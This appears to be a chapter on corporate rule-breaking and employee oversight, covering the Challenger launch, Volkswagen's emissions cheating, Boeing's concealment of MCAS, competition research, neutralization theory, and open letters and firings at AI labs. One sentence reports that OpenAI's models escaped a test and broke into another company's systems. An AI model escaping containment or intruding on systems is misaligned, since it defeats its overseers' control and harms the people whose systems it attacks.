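Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster. Six months before the launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. When forecasters predicted a freezing night at the launch site, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued in a teleconference with NASA that cold rubber would seal too slowly. More hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest previous launch, with the joints at 53°F, than on any other. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering,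 Robert Lund, agreed with them, and the company formally recommended against launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers objected. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again and gave up when they saw it was having no effect. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers to vote, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so another manager signed it in Utah.

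The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's most senior launch officials had never heard about the engineers' objections.

The engineers' evidence was less clear that night than it seems in hindsight. They had to admit that gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and their charts left out most of the flights without damage. When the commission included all the flights, it found signs of damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all four colder launches. NASA and Thiokol had also accepted damaged seals on earlier flights and gradually come to treat them as normal.

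Professional norms had some effect, since the engineers persuaded their company to oppose the launch, though only for part of an evening. NASA was also prepared to respect Thiokol's objection. But only Thiokol's managers could make or withdraw it, and NASA, their most important customer, was pressing them. McDonald's refusal to sign changed whose name was on the form. If any one of the engineers could have withheld the company's approval, the launch probably would not have happened that morning.

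Their written warnings and testimony mattered more afterwards, when the commission used them to reconstruct the decision. Thiokol moved McDonald to a lesser job after he testified, then put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress threatened its contracts. Boisjoly left the company and said colleagues had shunned him.

The Challenger launch is famous because it ended in disaster, so we can't use it to estimate how often engineers fail to stop an unsafe launch. When they do stop one, there is no accident to investigate and few people hear about it.

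### AI staff go public

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to let staff raise safety criticisms, create an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after other channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter and adds that private employees generally have weaker protection than public ones.

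A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. A copy of the signatory list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 names that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The total soon passed 1,200. An estimate quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

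The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and that both companies endorsed it. Employees were therefore mostly agreeing with their bosses that the government should act, since a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, perhaps because they didn't know how their employers would react.

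Other letters have put more direct pressure on employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one in which nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist military demands for looser limits on the use of AI. Some people have quit instead. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February.

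### The OpenAI dismissals

In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the dispute is over confidential material they allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. They deny wrongdoing and say former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

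Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could silence people, just as a fine at one paper mill made managers at others more careful. A researcher who used to discuss worrying results with outside experts may now wonder whether she would be fired for it, and so may the rest of her team. Such shared silence weakens the exposure model in large firms.

Enforcement by employees matters more at AI developers because few other people can see what happens inside these companies. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) observes that AI developers alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

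Some staff still talked to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside the two companies in November, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Those with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first. We can't tell from anonymous sources how widespread these views are, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist.

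OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost and had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Staff pressure may have contributed to these decisions, but the July break-in may have too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

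### How much power AI staff have

Leading AI researchers are scarce, and a company that loses a whole team may lose months of progress, so a threat to leave together can be powerful. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it could no longer trust him. To get him back, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares, which the crisis had put at risk.

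Shares can discourage employees from objecting because a report may lower the share price and because the company may fire them before their remaining shares vest. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million in shares and expects that reporting a violation would cut their price by 4%, losing her $200,000. If the company could also fire her before another $2 million in shares vested, the dismissal would cost her ten times as much. A rule against retaliation could remove the larger loss without requiring her to give up any shares.

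Departing employees have faced a similar threat. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company apologised and dropped the condition, but confidentiality terms remain and can stop an employee from showing outsiders the evidence that would make a warning credible. California's SB 53 now protects some staff who report catastrophic risks.

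Belief in a company's mission can motivate employees to object to misconduct but also discourage them from reporting it. Someone who joined an AI company to make the technology safe has a strong reason to object when it cuts corners. But if she thinks her employer is more careful than its rivals, she may worry that exposing it would help a less careful company, and that resigning would leave the work to less careful people. She is then most likely to argue internally, where managers can overrule her, as they overruled the engineers at Thiokol. If employees who lose faith in the company leave, those who remain will also be less inclined to report it.

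Because AI researchers are scarce, they probably have more influence than most employees, particularly over a single release that needs their work. Scarcity gives them much less influence over risks that only a few colleagues know about. Even fewer may know about such risks as AI does more of the work. In June 2026, according to Nolan's report on the July letter, Anthropic said its Claude models were already writing most of the code it added to its systems. If AI agents also run the tests and write up the results, a developer with 5,000 employees might have only five who would know that someone had skipped a safety check.

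## Reputable firms that broke the rules under competitive pressure

Volkswagen and Boeing had skilled engineers, in-house lawyers and famous reputations to protect, yet both deceived American regulators about a product they were trying to sell against strong rivals. Both companies later admitted the deception in agreements with prosecutors, which describe the decisions in unusual detail. Because the companies negotiated these agreements, the documents may omit facts that would have embarrassed them further.

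### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where selling diesel cars was an important strategic goal for the company. Carmakers had to meet much stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides in full from the 2007 model year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, the managers responsible for the engine realised that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the limits and attract enough American buyers.

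A larger engine from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, illustrates the drawbacks of complying. Its exhaust system removed nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution. Injecting enough to comply on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have shrunk the boot, and more frequent service visits.

The engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official emissions test, which regulators ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected the pattern, it kept emissions within the limit. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 35 times as much as the standard allowed. Volkswagen used the test results to get the certificates it needed from the EPA, and advertised the cars as "clean diesel". About 585,000 vehicles sold between 2009 and 2015 had such software.

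In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, which Volkswagen had borrowed from Audi, existed purely to beat the test and that they must not use it in that form. That autumn other engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them in November to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. A successor approved the project again after a heated meeting in October 2007. The agreement identifies six senior managers who knew about the software, all below the company's management board.

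People outside the engine department who might have stopped the fraud helped to hide it. In 2012 some of the cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to a supervisor responsible for quality and product safety, who told them to destroy the document they had shown him. The engineers then improved the software's ability to recognize a test by having it also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Some of them objected again, but another senior manager approved the change. In August 2015, when Volkswagen was about to confess, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. About 40 employees deleted thousands of files.

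At Volkswagen, objections kept going to managers whose own projects depended on how those objections were resolved. The company's later reforms suggest what it had lacked: it gave one member of the management board responsibility for legal affairs and compliance, reorganised its whistleblower system, and started a programme to audit its reforms to engine development.

Outsiders discovered the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three cars on the road and found that two, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The results reached Volkswagen in March 2014. Californian and federal regulators questioned the company for more than a year, while its managers offered false explanations and supposed fixes. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the Californian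 regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion to compensate owners and reduce pollution. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen scored 11 on the culpability scale described earlier. It started at five, gained five points for senior people's involvement and three for the destruction of evidence, and lost two for cooperating.

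These payments come to about $26,000 per car. If cheating earned Volkswagen an extra $2,000 per car, for example, it was worth doing only if the chance of discovery was below about 8%. The managers may well have thought the chance was that low, since regulators kept using the same published test. They had strong reasons to fear legal penalties and a loss of reputation, but only if someone found out.

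By 2014 this fear was making the violation worse. That April, a presentation to the supervisor responsible for quality and product safety set out the possible fines per vehicle. Because it had already sold the cars, Volkswagen could only confess and certainly pay, or keep lying and possibly avoid the fines.

Some engineers did feel a duty to comply, but like those at Thiokol, they could only object. The risk that employees would reveal the secret didn't protect the public for long either. If 40 people had known it for nine years, and each had independently had a 1% chance of revealing it each year, the chance of exposure would have been 97%. We don't know how many people knew throughout, but either very few did or they were much less likely to talk than the 1% figure assumes.

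### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in June 2011 as a "competitive answer" to a new plane from Airbus, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which does not name Airbus. Both planes promised to save fuel, but airlines that already flew older 737s had a reason to prefer the MAX if their pilots would need little extra training.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need for a new version of a plane, from Level A to Level E. Pilots can complete Level B in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and pilots cannot fly passengers while they train in it. One of Boeing's design objectives for the 737 MAX was that pilots would need no more than Level B training. In 2014 one Boeing technical pilot wrote to another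 that nothing could jeopardise Level B. The second pilot, who led the team that dealt with the FAA on training, wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing it "tens of millions of dollars".

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous version, and these pushed its nose up during sharp turns at high speed. Passenger flights don't normally include such turns, but the FAA could have refused to certify a plane that handled badly in them. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015 Boeing staff told the FAA group that decided on training that MCAS could activate only in these turns. The company later extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including speeds around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged whether the plane was airworthy about this change, but not the training group.

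The training group provisionally approved Level B in August 2016. The pilot who had feared losing Level B was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane by November, when he noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A few days earlier he had told other staff that admitting to a different change in the flight controls would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. The project was already more than five years old, so reopening that decision would presumably have threatened the schedule too. Boeing admitted that the two men then deliberately withheld what they knew from the training group, and that the chief pilot asked the group to remove MCAS from its report. The airlines' manuals did not mention the software either.

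Two 737 MAX planes crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights.

Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge after three years if it complied with the agreement. A jury acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so the company's admissions do not establish his guilt. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. *Boeing To Avoid Criminality In U.S. Deal For 737 MAX Crashes* (Bruno, 2025) reports that the department agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute. Under the new deal Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including a further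 $445 million for victims' families, according to Value the Markets' *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

The fine in the 2021 agreement was $243.6 million, exactly what Boeing had estimated it saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a firm only if the firm is certain to be caught, so this fine alone could not have deterred Boeing. The rest of the $2.5 billion went to airlines and victims' families, whom Boeing would have owed little or nothing if no plane had crashed.

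Reputation should have been a powerful motive here. An earlier section found that firms lose most when they harm their own customers, and nobody wants to buy or board a dangerous plane. But this loss also depended on a crash, and nothing in the agreement suggests that the two pilots expected one, whereas the threat to Level B was immediate and affected the chief pilot personally.

Other employees could not easily have exposed the deception either. Engineers knew that MCAS had changed, and some had told the FAA, but they would not have realised anything was wrong unless they also knew that a different FAA group was unaware of the change. Boeing later had all its engineers and the technical pilots report to its chief engineer instead of its business units. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice concluded in 2024 that the company had not sufficiently connected its compliance programme with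 its safety and quality programmes.

### When customers want the rule broken

Both violations gave buyers something they wanted, in one case a diesel car with a roomy boot and in the other a plane that needed little extra pilot training. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied a much more ordinary example, the private garages that test cars' emissions in New York State. A driver whose old car pollutes too much still wants it to pass. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the garage the following year, and a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars of repairs.

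A garage can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer. The computer then has to rerun its checks, and it marks each one as incomplete until the car has covered enough miles. Cars from before 2001 could pass with two incomplete checks, but newer cars were allowed only one, so cheating was easier with older cars.

The economists examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each extra rival led garages to pass about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

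The study controlled for each car's model, age and mileage, because garages in busy areas might see cleaner cars. It also looked at 442 garages that belonged to city governments, universities and utilities and tested only their own vehicles. These could not lose customers to a neighbour, and having more garages nearby did not make them more lenient. Competition increased leniency more for the older cars that were easier to pass dishonestly, and had little effect for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. New garages, which had the fewest regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did.

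This is good evidence that competition caused some of the cheating, but probably not most of it. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages using an older kind of test fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. The average garage had only 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, so these nearby rivals account for a percentage point or two. Rivals further away may matter too, but even a garage with no competitors might pass a car as a favour to a regular customer.

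### How competition can reduce felt duty

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer offers a more general reason for misconduct to spread. He assumes that business owners value behaving ethically but, as with most things they value, spend less on it when they are poorer. A firm that cuts its costs by breaking a rule can also cut its prices. Honest rivals have to match those prices, which lowers their owners' incomes and makes them willing to give up less to stay honest.

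Competition reduces m, the most a firm's owner would give up to avoid breaking a rule. Suppose the owner of a workshop earns $100,000 a year and would give up as much as 10% of it to avoid breaking a safety rule, so her m is $10,000. If complying costs her $8,000, she complies even if nobody would ever catch her. Then her rivals stop complying and lower their prices, and her income falls to $60,000. She would still give up 10% of her income, but that is now only $6,000, so she breaks the rule too.

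The argument applies only to misconduct that cuts costs or raises revenue. Shleifer illustrates this with two kinds of bribe. If an importer bribes a customs officer to charge less duty, the importer saves money, and competitors have to do the same or lose business. If an officer demands a bribe on top of the full duty, the importer's costs rise, so competition does not spread the practice, and the importer has a reason to complain.

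Shleifer doubts that appeals to conscience can do much to change firms that have no profit to spare. Protests may persuade Nike to stop its suppliers employing children, because people pay extra for its name, but an unknown supplier competing on price may not survive if it refuses to employ them. He also expects regulation to work poorly where the state enforces it weakly. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and people with more money will pay more for ethical conduct.

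This account fits the small trucking firms in an earlier section better than it fits Volkswagen or Boeing, which were not struggling to survive. Volkswagen's managers could have afforded to sell fewer diesels, and Boeing's could have afforded to pay for more training. In large companies the relevant income may be that of a manager or a project, and a project with an impossible target has nothing to spare for compliance even when the company is rich.

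### How competition can punish misconduct

Competition lets customers and workers leave a firm if they dislike what it does. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study that supports this view. The study used descriptions of each firm's products and its rivals' moves to measure the competitive threat it faced, and found less misconduct at firms under greater threat. Misconduct also fell in industries where large tariff cuts had suddenly let in foreign competitors. Firms that had misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only if they faced competition.

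Firms under competitive pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates, the opposite of what the workshop example predicts. The tariff result is stronger evidence than a simple correlation because individual firms did not choose when tariffs fell.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different things about what customers want and know. Drivers with dirty cars benefit from a lenient test, and the people harmed by the pollution are not part of the transaction, so competition rewards garages that cheat. But a restaurant that poisons its diners will lose customers if they can easily eat elsewhere. Competition also protects workers when they can tell which workplaces are dangerous and other employers are hiring.

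Boeing's passengers would have wanted a safer plane, but neither they nor the airlines knew how MCAS worked. Boeing could therefore lose business over it only after the crashes, and until then it gained a competitive advantage by promising cheap pilot training. Volkswagen's customers also lacked information, though many might have accepted extra pollution in return for a better car. When Volkswagen's cheating was exposed, the damage spread to other German carmakers, which reduced the benefit of having been honest.

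The theory has other exceptions. Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the people who would have to carry out the misconduct react emotionally to it. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, find that intense competition need not weaken the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions. However, it may lower the standards of unusually ethical suppliers and of non-profit organisations, which may need protection from it.

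### Forty-five experiments

Laboratory experiments can vary competition while keeping everything else the same, but researchers disagree about how to represent competition and morality in them. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent teams to design their own tests. They ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 people, about 400 per design, randomly assigning each person to a version with or without competition.

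In one experiment, participants earned 10p for each puzzle they said they solved. In the competitive version, they could also win 70p by reporting more than another player, and the researchers measured how much they exaggerated. In another experiment, some participants first competed for a £10 prize, and everyone then chose how much of 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. A randomly chosen person who competed would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

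The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, roughly twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. With sampling error included, a single new experiment could plausibly find anything from a fairly large harm (−0.48) to a moderate benefit (0.31). The project's leaders also divided the designs by quality, as rated by the other teams, and found evidence of harm only in the lower-rated half.

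The experiments suggest that competition by itself does not make people much less moral. But the participants were strangers playing online for pennies, with no jobs at risk and no boss telling them to go ahead. The drop in the workshop owner's m, for example, came from losing $40,000 of income, which no online experiment could reproduce.

### Why successful firms break the law

Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) found in *Why “Good” Firms do Bad Things* that large American manufacturers were more likely to act illegally when they had performed better than their own aspirations, and also when they had exceeded outsiders' expectations. The second effect was stronger among prominent firms. These results are the reverse of what we would expect if poverty made firms less honest. The sample contained 194 companies from 1990 to 1999, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Study*, which quotes the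 university's announcement.

The researchers offer two explanations, hubris and fear of loss. Managers who keep succeeding may come to think they will not get caught. They may also break the rules to meet expectations that their own success has raised, because few companies can sustain outstanding results and investors punish prominent ones most severely for disappointing them. In the expected-penalty model, hubris lowers managers' perceived probability of getting caught (p), and high expectations raise the gain from breaking the rules (g).

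This can be reconciled with Shleifer's argument if what matters is the gap between what managers have to achieve and what they can achieve legally. A workshop with falling prices and a celebrated company with impossible targets can both face a wide gap. Volkswagen's engine managers faced one because they had to sell diesels in a country whose emissions limits they could not meet with a car that buyers would want.

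### The violators nobody catches

The finding about prominent firms might instead reflect who gets caught. Suppose ten out of 100 prominent firms and ten out of 100 obscure ones break the law. If journalists and regulators catch half of the prominent offenders but only a fifth of the obscure ones, the records will contain five prominent offenders and two obscure ones. Prominent firms would then seem two and a half times as likely to offend, even though both groups offend at the same rate. Studies that find less misconduct where competition is stronger could have a similar problem if competition affects how often misconduct is detected.

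Case studies draw on an even narrower sample. Volkswagen's fraud became public because a university tested its cars on the road, and Boeing's because two planes crashed. A carmaker that gave up on selling diesels in America because it could not meet the emissions limits would have left no court records to study, and neither would a manager who listened to the engineers.

The study of Arthur Andersen's former clients by Dyck and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, gives an idea of how many violators stay hidden. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001, when the fraud at one of them, Enron, discredited the auditor. Its former clients then faced closer scrutiny. For frauds that had begun before the scandal, the economists compared the detection rate at these companies with the rate at others.

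If the closer scrutiny exposed three frauds per 100 former clients, for example, and ordinary scrutiny exposed one per 100 other companies, then ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of frauds, because even the closer scrutiny must have missed some. The economists' actual estimate of the share caught was 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. From this they calculated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a margin from 7% to 14%.

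The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports this assumption, finding that they had not restated their accounts more often. If they were one and a half times as likely to commit fraud, the estimated share of frauds detected would rise from a third to a half. The frauds are also only alleged, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. The economists' estimates of the share detected ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on how they defined misconduct.

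*Fraud Power Laws* finds that the largest fifth of detected misstatements account for 92% of the total amount misstated. Volkswagen and Boeing are similarly extreme cases, so they show how the motives for compliance can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Hidden violations also inflate estimates of excess compliance, because a firm that nobody has caught looks the same as one that obeys. Counting only detected securities fraud would suggest that about 97% of large companies were honest in a given year, when the better estimate is 90%, still a large majority. The detection rate for accounting fraud may be a poor guide to the rates for pollution or workplace safety violations.

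## How people in firms justify breaking the rules

Competition can make a violation profitable, but a manager who believes in the rule still has to live with having broken it. Many seem to do so easily. *Business as usual*, a review of research on corruption in organisations, notes that the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat needed the knowing help of many employees who gave to charity, looked after their children and had their neighbours' respect. One explanation is neutralization, a justification that lets people break a rule they accept without feeling like wrongdoers.

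### Five techniques

The idea comes from research on juvenile delinquents. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) disputed some sociologists' view that young offenders followed a moral code that reversed everyone else's. They noted that many delinquents felt guilty when caught, admired honest people and thought it wrong to rob certain victims, such as friends. None of this would make sense if delinquents believed stealing was right.

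Sykes and Matza started from the fact that most moral rules have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but not in self-defence, and courts accept pleas such as necessity and insanity. A delinquent stretches these exceptions to cover his own case, in ways no court would accept. Sykes and Matza described five ways of doing this, and people in firms can use all of them:

| Technique | What the person thinks | Example from a firm |
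|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | I had no choice | A plant manager blames head office for a budget that left no money to treat waste |
| Denying injury | Nobody got hurt | An accountant books next month's sales this month, because the money will arrive anyway |
| Denying the victim | They had it coming | A clinic overbills an insurer that it thinks cheats patients |
| Condemning the accusers | They are no better | A boatyard owner ignores an inspector because the city pollutes the same bay |
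| Appealing to higher loyalties | I did it for others | A director hides a fault because a recall would cost 300 people their jobs |

Sykes and Matza describe a second form of denying the victim, in which offenders think less about a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract. This form suits large companies well. For example, the engineers who programmed Volkswagen's cars to cheat on emissions tests would never meet most of the people who breathed the exhaust.

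In the extended condition from the first section, neutralization lowers m for one violation without changing the manager's general beliefs. Someone who would normally give up $10,000 of profit to stay within the law might give up only $1,000 after deciding that the rule was never meant for cases like his. He would still sincerely tell a researcher that people should obey the law. This may be one reason surveys of felt duty predict conduct so poorly.

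Sykes and Matza proposed a hypothesis about teenagers and called the evidence for it scattered and fragmentary. They also accepted that the techniques sometimes fail, since many delinquents feel ashamed anyway.

### How a justification becomes shared

A fraud in a large company may need dozens of people to go along with it for years. In 2003 the management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described three processes that make this possible and reinforce one another: institutionalization, rationalization and socialization.

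Suppose a chemical plant falls behind on its valve tests in a busy month, and a supervisor backdates one form. Nothing bad happens, so he does it again. The records now understate how long the tests take, so next year's budget pays for fewer technicians. The plant can no longer do all the tests, and backdating becomes routine without anyone having decided that it should (institutionalization). The technicians tell each other that the valves never fail and that the regulator only wants the paperwork (rationalization). A new technician first corrects a date, then fills in a missing reading, and after a few months signs for a whole test that never took place (socialization). By then she can't report the practice without exposing herself.

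In *Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas announcement of the research, Anand says that in most cases the behaviour "creeps up on people". He and Ashforth also wanted to explain "suicidal corruption", in which a firm does something likely to destroy it. Staff who no longer think of a practice as a violation have little reason to keep asking what would happen if somebody found out.

The account draws on organisations where corruption took hold, so we can't use it to estimate how often a first backdated form leads to nothing worse. Corruption may also take hold without small steps. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company where employees had, since its founding, accepted lying as an ordinary part of the job and as central to the company's commercial success. They concluded that the three processes had to fit together more closely there than in most cases of corruption.

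### NASA and the moving standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes something that looks similar, except that nobody was hiding wrongdoing. Engineers found damage to a booster seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage, decided that the seal still had a margin of safety, and flew again. When later flights returned with more damage, NASA and Morton Thiokol compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each safe return made the next decision to fly easier, and they came to accept damage that would have alarmed them in 1980. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

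A run of safe flights was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96^24, or about 38%.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures for accepting risks. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. People need a neutralization when they know they are breaking a rule, as several of Volkswagen's engineers did. At NASA the standard itself had changed, so the people applying it had nothing to excuse. Telling them to obey the rules would not have helped, because they thought they already were. They needed someone to compare the latest damage with the original design instead of with the last flight.

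### Interviews with offenders and a survey of students

The best-known evidence from business comes from the criminologist Michael Benson, who published interviews with 30 convicted white-collar offenders in 1985. Nearly all denied criminal intent, but their reasons depended on the crime. Men convicted of fixing prices said they had followed long-standing industry practice. Tax offenders said that everybody cheats a little or that they had made a mistake. Embezzlers more often admitted the crime but described it as out of character.

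These accounts fit the theory, but the offenders gave them after a conviction, when they had strong reasons to protect their reputations. They may not have thought of the justifications until they were in court. Benson also could not interview people who had considered the same crimes and decided against them.

In 2005, Nicole Leeper Piquero, Stephen Tibbetts and Michael Blankenship gave 133 business students a scenario about whether to go on marketing a harmful drug. Nobody had made the decision yet, so the students had no past choice to excuse. Those who endorsed some of the usual justifications were more willing to sell the drug, and so were those who expected co-workers and the board to approve. But the choice was imaginary, and the students answered everything in one sitting. Some might have agreed with the justifications because they already wanted to sell the drug.

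### Whether the justification comes first

Sykes and Matza argued that people often justify a violation to themselves before committing it, and that this makes the violation possible. If people invented justifications only afterwards, to feel better, removing the justifications would not prevent any violations. The same person can do both, since a manager who makes up an excuse after his first false report can use it again before filing the second.

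Researchers could separate the two by recording what employees believe and then following their conduct for a year or more, or by reading emails written before a decision. They can also give an excuse to randomly chosen people and observe how they behave. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, participants behaved more selfishly when they could avoid finding out whether their choice would hurt another player. This suggests that having an excuse, here something close to denying injury, can change behaviour, though the participants were playing for only a few dollars.

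In 2013, Jordan Barlow and colleagues showed people messages about a company's password policy and then asked what they would do in various scenarios. Messages that rebutted common excuses reduced people's stated willingness to break the policy about as much as messages about punishment did. General moral reminders look less promising. A 2008 study reported that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but when many laboratories repeated the experiment a decade later, the reminder did not reduce cheating. Ashforth and Anand argue, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, that "only systemic responses can reverse systemic normalization." If they are right, neither kind of message would do much once a practice has become part of the budget.

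### The less careful rival

AI developers often argue that if they held back, a less careful company or country would take the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

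The argument may well be true as a claim about incentives. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if a careful developer leads and 15% if a careless one does. If the careful developer quits, the risk is 15%. If it stays and has an even chance of leading, the average risk is 10%, so the public is better off with the careful developer in the race.

The result depends on how much the extra competitor speeds everyone up and how careful it really is, and nobody knows either number. If the added speed raises the risk by six points whoever leads, the total is 16%, and the careful developer should have quit. If that developer's true figure is 13% instead of 5%, staying reduces the risk only to 14%, and one extra point from speed cancels the benefit. A company is badly placed to judge its own figure, and several rivals can each believe they are the careful one.

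Amodei acknowledges the first difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy responsible practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He says this works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. If rivals copy good practices, however, holding back should disadvantage a company less than the argument about careless rivals implies.

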